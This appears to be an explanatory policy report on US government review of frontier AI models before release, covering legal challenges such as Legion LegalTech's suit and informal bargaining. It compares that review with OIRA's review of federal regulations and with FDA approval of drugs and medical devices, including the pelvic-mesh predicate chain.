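# Government review of frontier AI models before release, and how firms and litigants get around it

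## Kinds of pre-release review and ways to contest it

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, to cut foreign nationals off from its two most advanced models, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer. One customer was Legion LegalTech, a small California firm that makes drafting software for litigators. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, learned of the order only when his access stopped mid-project, according to his sworn *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026). Legion sued the government on 23 June. A week later the department withdrew the order, and Legion regained access and dropped the case before any judge had ruled on whether the order was lawful. The government never disclosed the criteria behind the order.

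Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some governments examine these models before the public may use them, and others propose to, partly because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. This is called a pre-release review, or gate. The order against Anthropic came after release and outside any review procedure, but Legion still had to find out who had decided, on what grounds, and where to object, as does anyone who disagrees with a gate's decision.

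### Four degrees of legal force

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) places government permits on a line from complete exemption to complete prohibition. Near the exemption end, an activity is "permitted until prohibited", and near the prohibition end, it is "prohibited until permitted". Reviews of AI models fall along the same line.

| Kind of review | May the firm release without a yes? | If the government stays silent |
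|---|---|---|
| Licence | No | The model stays barred, unless the rule makes approval automatic after a deadline |
| Notification with a waiting period | Yes, once the period has run | Release becomes lawful at the end of the period |
| Notification alone | Yes, as soon as it has given notice | Release goes ahead |
| Voluntary review | Yes, and it need not take part | Silence has no legal effect |

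Notification rules can also give an agency the power to block a plan. Under what Biber and Ruhl call a notice-of-intent system, the applicant tells the agency what it plans and may proceed unless the agency moves to stop it. A government can also move to stricter kinds of review over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps wait for approval. The proposal concerns training, which comes before release, but the steps would be the same for release.

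By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal testing body, had voluntary review agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Hatheway (2026) noted in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. In June, Executive Order 14409 called for a further voluntary framework, with government access to certain models for up to 30 days. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that after the order against Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional. Developers may face that pressure even though no statute requires them to submit a model.

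### Triggers, clocks and defaults

Two reviews of equal legal force can produce very different behaviour, depending largely on the trigger, the rule that determines which models the review covers. Many measures base the trigger on the amount of computation used in training, because a developer knows the figure in advance. The threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in several American measures and bills. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts training computation as a first screen but not as a measure of danger, since more efficient methods and further training that uses little computation can make a model more capable without pushing it over the threshold. A test of what the model can do comes closer to measuring danger, but a developer may be unable to predict the result, especially if the threshold is classified.

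It also matters who makes the decision. A technical agency, an intelligence service and a president's staff have different expertise and loyalties, and courts treat them differently.

The review clock is the time the reviewer has to decide, along with the rules on when it starts and whether anyone can extend it. A 30-day limit gives a firm little protection if the reviewer can call the file incomplete on day 29 and start again. De Mooy criticizes the 2026 federal framework for not defining when the clock started, what justified an extension, or what happened when time ran out.

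The default rule determines what happens if the review period expires without a decision. If the model can then be released, an overworked agency must act in time or lose its say. If the model stays barred, the agency loses nothing by delaying, while each day harms the developer, whose product rivals may overtake within weeks. De Mooy wants release to be allowed at expiry unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its basis. A dangerous model could then reach the public because the office was short of staff or the developer handed over its material late. Keeping the model barred avoids that risk but could lead to an indefinite ban that nobody ever had to justify.

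To let developers contest a decision, De Mooy asks for written reasons, a specified way to get any restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different government authority. Where a review offers none of these, a developer who thinks the reviewer made a mistake can go to court or call officials directly.

### Taking an agency to court

Most challenges to US federal agencies are brought under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Its conditions for judicial review, which the Congressional Research Service sets out in *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), help determine which disputes over AI models reach a judge.

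Under the Act, courts review only final agency action, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and its decision fixes someone's rights or has legal consequences. Refusing a licence plainly qualifies. Non-binding guidance may not, and some courts have turned away challenges to agencies' negotiating positions and press releases. The Act does not cover the President, because the Supreme Court does not count the President as an agency. A developer that holds a model back after a call from an official may therefore have nothing to challenge under the Act.

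Whoever sues also needs standing, meaning a concrete harm that the agency's action caused and that a court order would probably cure. A developer that has failed to get a licence meets this test easily, but a customer may not. In Legion's case, the order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, so the government could have argued that Anthropic's choice caused an American customer's loss. Legion had at least a partial answer, because its complaint pointed to software developers in Canada who had lost access, as NDTV reported in *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. No court ruled on whether Legion had standing.

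If a case gets past these conditions, the judge can ask whether Congress gave the agency the power it used and whether the agency followed the required procedure. Since 2024 courts have decided the question of power without deferring to the agency's reading of the statute. They also ask whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". Under that test the judge reviews the agency's reasoning and does not choose the better policy. The agency must have looked at the relevant data and connected the facts to its choice, and it must defend the decision on the grounds it gave at the time. An order without reasons is therefore vulnerable. But courts sometimes defer heavily to technical predictions, and a forecast of how people would misuse a model is a technical prediction. A firm may add a constitutional claim, for instance that a bar on publishing a model is a prior restraint on speech.

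All this takes months or years, while developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the parties often fight over a preliminary injunction, which suspends a government measure while the case continues. The plaintiff must generally show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm a later judgment could not repair, and that the balance of interests, including the public's, favours the order. An early win can bring quick relief without showing how the larger dispute will end. Anthropic won an injunction in March 2026, in a separate dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (Mayrell, 2026) reports that the government then told its agencies to stop applying the measures, and appealed. In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case (Law360, *DC Circ.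 Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

Mootness can stop a case even sooner. A court drops a case once no live dispute remains, so a government may be able to end a suit by withdrawing the measure. In principle, a defendant who stops after being sued must still satisfy the court that the conduct will not recur, but some appeals courts give government defendants more benefit of the doubt than private ones. Legion did not test this, because it dropped its claims itself, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The timing does not prove that the suit made the government retreat, because Anthropic was working with the administration on a solution during the same weeks.

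### Informal channels

An informal channel is contact between a firm and a government outside any published procedure, such as a call, a meeting or a promise that neither side announces. In June 2026 the Axios newsletter *AI+ Government* called a run of federal interventions with individual companies, made without clear rules, "shadow AI policy". In one intervention that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick personally pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to get other agencies' agreement before even a limited launch of the company's GPT-5.6 model, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, which drew on reporting by The Guardian.

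Both sides have reasons to prefer this route. It is quick, it keeps technical secrets out of court files, and it lets a developer avoid suing an office it will soon need again. The drawbacks fall largely on people who are not involved, such as customers and smaller competitors.

Biber and Ruhl describe negotiation over terms as a normal part of case-by-case permitting, so bargaining does not by itself show that a review has failed. Permit negotiations, however, end in an order that a court can examine, while an unpublished understanding produces no such order.

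### Forms of avoidance

A firm can also arrange matters so that the review never applies. The main ways are these:

- Relabelling: the developer presents a new model as an update, a research preview or some other product that the rule does not cover.
- Splitting: it divides a system, or the work of training it, into parts that each fall outside the trigger.
- Staying under a threshold: it keeps the measured quantity, such as training computation, just below the limit and gains capability by other means.
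- Staged release: it gives the model to selected customers first, so that the step the rule regulates comes late or never.
- Releasing elsewhere: it launches first, or only, in a country without the requirement.
- Open-weight release: it publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, which may take the model outside a review written for closed products and makes any later recall close to impossible.

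The same conduct can be avoidance in one place and compliance in another. OpenAI, for example, staged its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It is unclear whether the federal framework covers open-weight models, because the White House has not published the text. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering models whose code the developer keeps private, which would leave an opening for open-weight models. But *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials discussed open-source models with industry.

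### The displacement claim

The displacement claim is that pre-release review moves disputes about release to other venues more than it settles them. Someone who objects to a decision, a delay or an expected refusal goes to a court or an informal channel instead of using the review's own procedure. A dispute counts as displaced only if the review caused it and the parties pursued it outside the review.

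The way to contest a review probably depends on whether the review is legally binding. A licensing system produces refusals, which are the sort of final action that courts review. A voluntary system produces few or none, so firms that disagree with it will probably tend to bargain privately. According to a June 2026 analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, a government might choose a voluntary system because courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme that had no plausible basis in statute.

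Lawsuits support the claim when they challenge a review decision, its lateness or its legal basis. So do terms that a firm and officials negotiate outside the procedure and that change when a model is released or who may use it. Products rerouted to avoid review should also be counted, because their disputes never enter the process and widespread avoidance can make a review look uncontested. The claim would be weaker if developers mostly resubmitted, appealed internally or accepted published conditions, and then released on schedule. The best comparison is with similar products that faced no review, but it is seldom available.

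A count of the lawsuits would mislead because they challenge different things. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued five AI developers to freeze frontier development (Nagle, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, 2026). They sued the companies directly, so their case did not depend on a government decision. Legion did challenge a government order, but the federal framework was still unfinished in June 2026, and there was no working procedure from which the dispute could move to court. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September over the framework's secrecy, not the fate of any model, after asking four agencies for the framework's text, participants and legal basis. "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify," its lawyers wrote in the *Complaint* (2026).

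Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog's summary of the official letter, reports that the government's answer on 30 October listed 30 records and withheld all of them. Twenty-eight were messages to AI developers naming the partners cleared for early access to a model. Outsiders can now tell that officials cleared particular organisations, but not which ones or why. Lawsuits leave better evidence, because they create a public file with dates, parties and arguments, but the people who sue are not a fair sample of those who object. Anthropic had the most direct grievance, yet it was negotiating while Legion was in court. During that time it said it was "grateful to the administration", as Business Standard reported in *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

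Models that developers keep just under a threshold, launch abroad or shelve are even harder to trace, because they never reach a reviewer and no agency has a file on them. Researchers can look for indirect signs, such as an unusual number of models just below a computing limit or a launch that comes months later in one country than in its neighbours. But cost, language support and ordinary commercial caution can produce the same patterns.

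## White House review of federal regulations

Scholars have spent decades looking for avoidance and informal bargaining in an older American system for reviewing regulations. Before a federal agency publishes an important rule, such as a limit on a pollutant, it must send the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). When Nou (2013) described the system in *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review*, OIRA was reviewing about 500 to 700 actions a year, enough for statistical study.

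Congress created OIRA in 1980. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to clear their rules with it, and in 1993 President Clinton replaced that order with Executive Order 12866, which still governs the process.

### How a review proceeds

An agency gives OIRA a list of the rules it is planning and marks those it considers "significant". Only significant rules go through review. OIRA has ten working days to add others, and its judgement prevails if the agency disagrees. A rule is significant if it may do any of the following:

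- affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm a sector of it, jobs, the environment, public health, or state and local governments;
- clash with what another agency is doing or planning;
- materially change the budgetary effect of benefits, grants, user fees or loan programmes;
- raise novel legal or policy issues.

More than 80% of the rules that OIRA reviews fall below the dollar threshold and qualify on other grounds, according to a figure from Cass Sunstein, a former head of OIRA, cited in *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA* (Mendelson and Wiener, 2014). Crossing the threshold mainly adds work for the agency, which must then quantify costs and benefits as far as it can and compare its rule with alternatives. OIRA's list of pending reviews, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), uses the same $100 million threshold that Reagan's order set in 1981,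 although inflation has made it much lower in real terms.

Once OIRA has the draft and the agency's analysis, these limits apply:

| Situation | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Preliminary notice, before a proposed rule | 10 working days |
| Proposed or final rule | 90 calendar days |
| Rule that OIRA has reviewed before, with no material change in the facts | 45 days |
| Extension approved by OMB's director | Up to 30 more days, once |
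| Extension requested by the agency head | No limit stated |

The wording on extensions is ambiguous. Heinzerling, in *A Pen, a Phone, and the U.S. Code*, reads it as allowing at most 120 days, and only if OMB and the agency both agree. On a more literal reading, an agency head can ask for any amount of extra time, and the White House can press the agency head to ask.

OIRA may clear a rule with or without changes. For example, a proposal on fees for foreign students' work permits reached OIRA on 20 August 2026 and left on 11 September marked "Consistent with Change" (Financial Express, *US OPT fee proposal clears White House review*, 2026). OIRA may also return a rule for reconsideration, but must explain why in writing. These return letters are the closest the system has to a published refusal, and they have been scarce. Mendelson and Wiener count 42 review and return letters that OIRA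 posted under one administrator in the George W. Bush years. They found only one return letter from the Obama administration up to the time they wrote, a 2011 letter sending back an ozone standard. An agency can also withdraw its rule, and the public may never learn why.

If the review period ends and OIRA has not returned the rule, the agency may publish it. De Mooy recommends a similar default of release for AI models. An agency head who disagrees with OIRA can take the dispute to the President or Vice President.

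Companies and campaign groups cannot appeal in this way, but they can ask OIRA for a meeting during the review. Only the administrator or a chosen deputy may meet them, and OIRA must invite the agency and publicly log who attended and what they discussed. After publication, the agency must identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion. Compliance has been poor, according to evidence collected by Mendelson and Wiener. The researcher Wendy Wagner found marked-up drafts of some rules but could not tell OIRA's edits from the agency's own.

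Under its last substantive clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so opponents cannot sue over the review itself. Executive Order 14409 on frontier AI has a similar clause. Opponents can still challenge the finished rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, though how often they do so varies widely. According to figures that Nou cites, courts reviewed 13 of 28 significant hazardous-waste rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued from 1988 to 1990, but litigants took only seven of its more than 90 rules on hazardous air pollutants to judgment. A pending review can also keep a case out of court. In 1984 a federal appeals court declined to examine an early notice from the Food and Drug Administration, partly because OMB had yet to review the proposal and might change it.

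### The extension to independent agencies

Until 2025, White House review did not cover the independent agencies, which Congress had partly insulated from presidential control. Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed in February 2025, extended review to them and exempted only the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The change affected at least 20 boards and commissions, according to Insurance Journal (2025). They had to start asking OIRA by 21 April whether their planned rules were significant, according to the law firm Orrick (2025).

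In May 2025 OIRA finished its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. In January 2026 the FTC, the federal consumer protection and competition agency, said it would have to wait for OIRA before publishing even a preliminary notice about one of its rules. Mendelson and Wiener had listed independent status among the ways an agency could avoid OIRA review, so the 2025 order ended a known way around review by extending it to independent agencies.

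### Review times and informal review

An agency may publish a rule after 90 days of silence from OIRA, but agencies have often waited longer. Copeland (2013), in *Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs*, studied these delays for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. According to the Conference's draft statement (2013), the average review took 51 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Nearly two dozen of the reviews that OIRA completed in 2013 had lasted more than a year. Reviews longer than 90 days rose from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012. A proposed rule on silica dust stayed at OIRA for over two and a half years, as the Center for Progressive Reform complained in *Weak Tea and Wide of the Mark*.

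These figures cover only the formal review. Copeland also interviewed senior officials from 11 departments and agencies, who spoke anonymously. According to the summary in the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*, a key cause of delay was the growing use of informal reviews, which often lasted many months or even years. OIRA staff and agencies had talked informally about scheduling since the early 1980s, but the newer practice let OIRA work through a draft before the agency formally submitted it and the official review period began. According to Wagner's research, OIRA also interprets the disclosure rules as excluding changes made during informal review.

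Informal review is the best-documented displacement in this system. It moves the argument over a rule's content out of the written procedure to a stage with no deadline and no return letter. The evidence is testimony from officials who had reason to blame the White House for their own lateness, and it does not show what share of rules went through informal review. Claims Journal reported in *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year* (2013) that the Conference thought the 2012 slowdown might have been political, since it was an election year.

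In *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) used data on more than 22,000 reviewed regulations to test the common view that OIRA is simply the President's instrument. They argue that explaining its reviews requires political factors, the office's organisational capacity and the interaction between the two. OIRA's staff fell from over 80 in the 1980s to under 50 by 2014, while the range of documents it reviewed grew. A long review may therefore result from White House objections to a rule or from a shortage of staff to review it.

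OIRA can also review rules very quickly. In April 2026 it was often clearing financial agencies' rules within two to three weeks, according to *CFPB Nears Finalization Of Overhauled Small Business Loan Data Collection Rule* (Lampo, 2026). The rule in that article would reduce reporting duties, as the administration wanted. OIRA had already shortened the timetable for deregulatory actions in an October 2025 memo, according to Regulation Writers, a training firm. This speed is therefore weak evidence of how OIRA would treat a rule that the President opposed.

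### Whether procedure slows rulemaking

Long reviews do not necessarily slow rulemaking as a whole. The political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee have repeatedly tested the claim that rulemaking has "ossified" and found little support for it. Many legal scholars hold this view, arguing that comment procedures, required analyses and the threat of lawsuits have made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies issue too few rules, too late.

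Yackee and Yackee's broadest federal test, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. Agencies issued a sizeable number of rules fairly quickly. Procedural constraints even seemed to speed rules up, although this effect might fade or reverse as a proposal aged. The same scholars examined the years 1950 to 1990 in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012). They surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states for *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), and the answers suggested that state agencies also issue many rules.

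These studies concern procedure in general, but a 1992 study by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong looked directly at OMB review. It covered 150 EPA rules and found almost no meaningful association between review and the time a rule took, according to *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012). Nou cites averages of 844 days under Clinton and 813 under George W. Bush from a rule's first appearance on the published agenda to its completion. Two reviews of 51 days, one for the proposal and one for the final rule, would take up about an eighth of that time, which makes the 1992 finding plausible.

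Critics answer that speed and volume are the wrong measures. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, proposes judging delay by what experts in an agency's work consider too long, and many of those experts report serious harm. Counts of completed rules also leave out those that an agency dropped or never began. Still, the Yackees' evidence is much broader than the case histories behind the ossification claim, and it suggests that another layer of review need not stop an agency from making rules. It does not rule out severe delays for a few contested rules, which Copeland found.

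### A lawsuit over delay

People who want a delayed rule can rarely sue over the delay. *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), which arose under Reagan's order, is an exception. In November 1984 Congress told the EPA to issue final standards by 1 March 1985 for underground hazardous-waste tanks that inspectors cannot enter. The EPA missed the deadline without having published even a proposal, and OMB began reviewing the draft on 4 March.

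Reagan's order gave OMB ten days to review a rule of this size but let it extend the review indefinitely. OMB extended the review on 25 March, and by mid-April it was asking for substantive changes. The EPA wanted the tanks to contain every leak, while OMB wanted to prevent only leaks that a risk analysis showed to threaten human health. The Environmental Defense Fund and two individuals sued the EPA and OMB on 30 May, and OMB cleared the proposal 13 days later. As with Legion's suit against the Commerce Department, the timing does not prove that the lawsuit made the government act, since the EPA and OMB were still negotiating over the text.

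The judge, Thomas Flannery, had access to internal documents that both offices had filed under seal. They showed that the EPA could have published its proposal by 31 March and that OMB's demands had contributed to a delay of about three months. The EPA had also sent OMB 169 regulations with deadlines set by statute or a court, and OMB had extended its review 86 times. The average delay was 91 days.

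In January 1986 Flannery ordered the EPA to issue the final standards by 30 June, the date the government had asked for. He also declared that OMB had no authority to hold rules issued under the 1984 law past a statutory deadline, which the plaintiffs could use against later delays. But he refused an injunction against OMB because he thought it would be premature and would intrude on consultation within the executive branch.

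The ruling depended on the deadline in the statute, and Reagan's order itself exempted rules whose review would conflict with such a deadline. Without a deadline, a plaintiff has a weak case. Courts compel only actions that the law requires, and they usually defer to an agency's timetable if Congress has set no date, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Agency Delay*. Percival (1987), who had been the plaintiffs' lead counsel, still expected political oversight to remain a key check on OMB. Later litigants have tended to target the agency. In 2013 a judge ordered the Food and Drug Administration to propose new dates for overdue food safety rules. According to Farber and O'Connell, however, the White House's part in those rules mattered more than the published steps and stayed outside judicial oversight.

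### Lobbying during review

Companies that want a rule changed have an easier route through the meetings that the order allows. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) tested whether lobbying at this stage is associated with changes to the text. They used plagiarism-detection software to compare the drafts of more than 1,500 regulations with the versions that emerged from OMB review, then matched the results to records of OIRA's meetings. They analyzed the data with a selection model, which is designed for cases that did not enter the sample at random.

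Rules that attracted lobbying changed more. Change was also more likely when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. This association does not show that lobbying caused the changes, because business groups may concentrate on rules that are already likely to change. Software that measures altered text also cannot show whether an alteration matters. An earlier study by Steven Croley (2003) found relatively little bias in OIRA's reviews.

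These meetings belong to the published procedure and leave a record, so they do not count as displacement. But they give organised parties a second chance to make their case after the public comment period, when outsiders may not have seen the final draft. In a 2026 note, *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm advised companies to request a meeting quickly for that reason. OIRA issued guidance in July 2026 that was meant to widen public participation, according to *New OIRA Guidance Seeks Greater Public Participation* (Petersen, 2026).

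### How agencies might avoid review

Agencies have reasons to keep a rule away from OIRA altogether. A reversal can waste years of drafting, and the agency may think that it understands the subject better than the White House does. Nou, who had worked at OIRA, starts from the reviewer's limited time. If an agency makes a decision more expensive to review, the President's staff will examine and reverse fewer of its decisions. She calls this self-insulation and describes four methods:

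- Bypass: the agency makes policy in a form that OIRA does not normally review.
- Scrutiny calibration: it adjusts how much examination a rule attracts, for instance through the quality of its cost-benefit analysis.
- Timing: it submits the rule when OIRA has little time left, such as just before a legal deadline.
- Coalition building: it gathers allies, so that reversing the rule becomes politically costly.

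Nou's article offers a theory with illustrations and a set of predictions, but no statistical test of how common any of this is.

Mendelson and Wiener extend the list of avoidance tactics to 12. An agency might split a large rule into small ones, understate its effects, adopt a private or international standard, leave the matter to the states, or settle a lawsuit on terms that require it to regulate. They take no position on whether avoidance is a serious problem or an illusory one. Their main contribution is to treat dealings between an agency and the reviewing office as a repeated game, in which an agency that evades review today must bring its next rule to the same office.

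Splitting a rule into smaller ones to avoid review takes staff time and exposes each part to concentrated opposition. Any company that dislikes the result can alert OIRA, which makes the final decision on whether a rule is significant and can demand more information about the agency's later rules. According to one report, OIRA responded to the risk of splitting by getting an agency to accept review of rules with effects above just $25 million. Agencies also can't reliably avoid review by issuing guidance, which states an agency's view without the procedure required for binding rules. OIRA reviews important guidance too, and its staff watch what agencies publish. In 1993 the head of OIRA learned from the *Washington Post* about meat-labelling requirements that the Agriculture Department had not submitted, and a telephone call was enough to bring them under review.

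Mendelson and Wiener therefore conjecture that the tactics scholars discuss most are among the least successful, and that enforcement cases and lawsuit settlements work better because OIRA has more trouble detecting or responding to them. Closing one route may also push agencies towards another that is harder to monitor, which was Stuart Shapiro's objection to wider review of guidance.

Agencies can combine provisions as well as split them. Nou and Stiglitz (2018), in *Regulatory Bundling*, found that the number of subjects in a single final rule had grown over the previous two decades, varied widely between agencies, and tended to be higher than in proposed rules. A large rule takes longer to examine, and a weak provision in it may pass alongside popular ones, so the trend is consistent with an attempt to weaken review. It is equally consistent with an attempt to save work by running one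 procedure instead of several. Nou and Stiglitz say the causes need further study.

### Evidence against widespread avoidance

Statistical tests give the avoidance theories little support. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, scholars had speculated that agencies were turning to guidance partly to escape the burden of dealing with OIRA. *Strategic or Sincere?* (Raso 2010) is the most direct test of this theory and was the first large-scale analysis of whether agencies abuse guidance in this way. It found that agency leaders did not issue guidance strategically, use it to carry out ideological policies, or produce it on a large scale. Raso concluded that critics had overstated the problem and generalized from a few egregious examples.

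Alex Acs and Charles Cameron tested whether OIRA review deterred agencies from issuing economically significant rules. They found no such effect in data on 25 agencies from 1995 to 2010, which Mendelson and Wiener summarize. They also found no clear evidence of splitting, although the number of an agency's rules that qualified as significant varied with how closely OIRA audited it.

Neither that last result nor Raso's later work rules out some avoidance. In an unpublished 2013 paper, he found that agencies sidestepped some analytical requirements imposed by statute, and he inferred that they did so where the risk of a lawsuit was low. Courts may therefore discourage agencies from avoiding duties that courts enforce, but courts do not enforce OIRA review.

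Critics of guidance point to its volume. The Pacific Legal Foundation, in *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking*, counted more than 73,000 federal guidance documents in fall 2020 and almost 110,000 in summer 2022. The increase followed the 2021 repeal of restrictions on guidance. The count does not distinguish policies that should have been rules from routine advice on filling in forms. Raso's study is better evidence of agencies' motives, though it predates this growth.

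Agencies do appear to avoid OIRA review, but rarely in the ways that researchers can count. The tests provide the least evidence about lawsuit settlements and enforcement cases, the tactics that Mendelson and Wiener think are more likely to escape OIRA.

### Why agencies are an imperfect model for firms

Both sides of an OIRA review work for the President, which limits how far these studies apply to AI developers. An agency's political leaders often share the President's aims, and its career staff may deal with the same OIRA officials for decades. In 2026 Russell Vought ran OMB while serving as acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so his bureau was sending its rules to an office he supervised.

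An agency that loses an argument with OIRA will ordinarily take it to the President, who oversees both. An AI developer and its reviewer have no common superior, and the developer can sue if a review goes badly, so the lack of lawsuits by agencies does not show that companies would be equally restrained. A developer can also launch its product in another country, which an agency cannot do with a federal rule. The comparison holds better for repeated dealings, since a company that expects to bring its next model to the same officials has reason to keep their goodwill.

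The effect of the default rule also depends on who loses money from a delay. When a safety rule waits at OIRA for a year, most of the harm falls on the people it would have protected, and the agency's leaders may prefer waiting to defying the White House. A drug company awaiting approval, or a developer with a finished model, loses sales every day. If the law allowed release on day 91, a developer would have a much stronger reason than an agency to stop waiting, unless the government had some other leverage over the developer.

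## Approval of drugs and medical devices in the United States

Drug companies must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. People who call for "an FDA for AI" usually have this strict system in mind. *Certified Safe* (2024), for instance, argues that approval rules for frontier models deserve serious consideration. But the FDA also oversees medical devices, most of which reach patients after a much lighter review or none.

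### The full approval route

A 1938 law once let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were insufficient, and each time she declared the application incomplete, the 60 days began again. She was still asking for evidence in November 1961, when a German doctor linked the drug to severe birth defects.

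Kelsey's power to restart the review period kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but Richardson-Merrell had meanwhile given the drug to more than 1,000 of the country's doctors as an "investigational" product, a form of staged release that the law barely controlled. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a drug now stays off the market unless the FDA approves it. Congress also required proof that a drug works and tightened the rules on trials.

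A new drug now goes through these steps:

1. After laboratory and animal tests, the company sends the FDA its plan for human trials. It may start them after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold.
2. Phase 1 trials test safety and dosage in a small group. Phase 2 trials look for early signs of benefit in patients. Phase 3 trials are larger and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.
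3. The company submits the results. FDA staff examine the data, sometimes consult a committee of outside experts, and settle the wording of the label with the company.
4. The FDA approves the drug for stated uses or sends a letter listing what is missing, which the company can answer with new evidence.

The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, according to OncoDaily's *FDA CDER Releases 15th Annual New Drug Therapy Approvals Report for 2025*.

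The amount of review a medical device gets depends on its risk, and since 1976 the FDA has sorted devices into three classes. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, only have to meet general rules on matters such as manufacturing and labelling. Class II devices pose moderate risks. Class III devices, such as heart valves, normally need a full review, called premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must usually run clinical trials.

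### The lighter route for devices

Most devices that the FDA reviews go through the 510(k) process, named after a section of the governing statute. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The filing is legally called a "premarket notification", but it works as a licence because the manufacturer must wait for the FDA's finding before selling the device.

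FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* gives these figures for the year to September 2025:

| Route | What the manufacturer must show | FDA's target for a decision | Applications received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory committee | 90 |
| De Novo | The same assurance, for a lower-risk device with no predicate | 150 days | 69 |
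| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | 90 days | 4,151 |

The FDA therefore received about 46 equivalence claims for every full application. Some of the 90 full applications were for major changes to approved devices. Smaller changes go through shorter procedures. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counted 41 original premarket approvals in 2025 and 2,210 supplements to earlier ones. Many more devices face no review before sale. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) reported that 67% of device types listed with the FDA from 2002 to 2007 were exempt, nearly all of them in Class I.

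The 90-day target covers only part of the time a manufacturer waits. The clock starts only when the FDA has a file complete enough to accept, and it stops while the manufacturer answers a formal request for more information. For 510(k) applications from the year to September 2024, the FDA met its target in 99% of the cases it could assess, but the average time from submission to decision was 139 days, missing a separate goal of 124. If the FDA runs late, the device still can't be sold, but the agency may lose an increase in the fees manufacturers pay for reviews.

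Manufacturers also ask for advice before they apply. The FDA received 4,502 such requests in the year to September 2025, more than the number of 510(k) applications and 26% above the average for the previous five years. Like the informal reviews at OIRA, these exchanges let both sides settle problems before the review period begins. Unlike those reviews, they follow a published procedure with a deadline and written feedback, so they remain part of the review even though the public does not see them.

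### From hernia mesh to pelvic mesh

A manufacturer can use a device that was itself cleared by comparison as the predicate for its next one. Over several rounds, a product can move a long way from anything that was tested. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* traces one such chain:

1. Mersilene, a polyester mesh for repairing hernias, was on sale before the 1976 device law, so its manufacturer had never had to prove to the FDA that it was safe and effective.
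2. The manufacturer of ProteGen, a sling for treating incontinence in women, cited Mersilene as its predicate, although nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor.
3. Manufacturers of later pelvic meshes cited ProteGen, and surgeons adopted their products quickly, before full trial data existed.

Each claim of equivalence compared a new mesh with an older one, and no step required proof that mesh was safe in the pelvis. ProteGen's manufacturer withdrew it in 1999, but the clearances that relied on it remained in force. A voluntarily recalled device can still serve as a predicate, the older device to which a new one is compared (UCSF, 2013). After many women had suffered lasting injuries, the FDA moved meshes for vaginal repair of pelvic organ prolapse into Class III in 2016. In 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling them.

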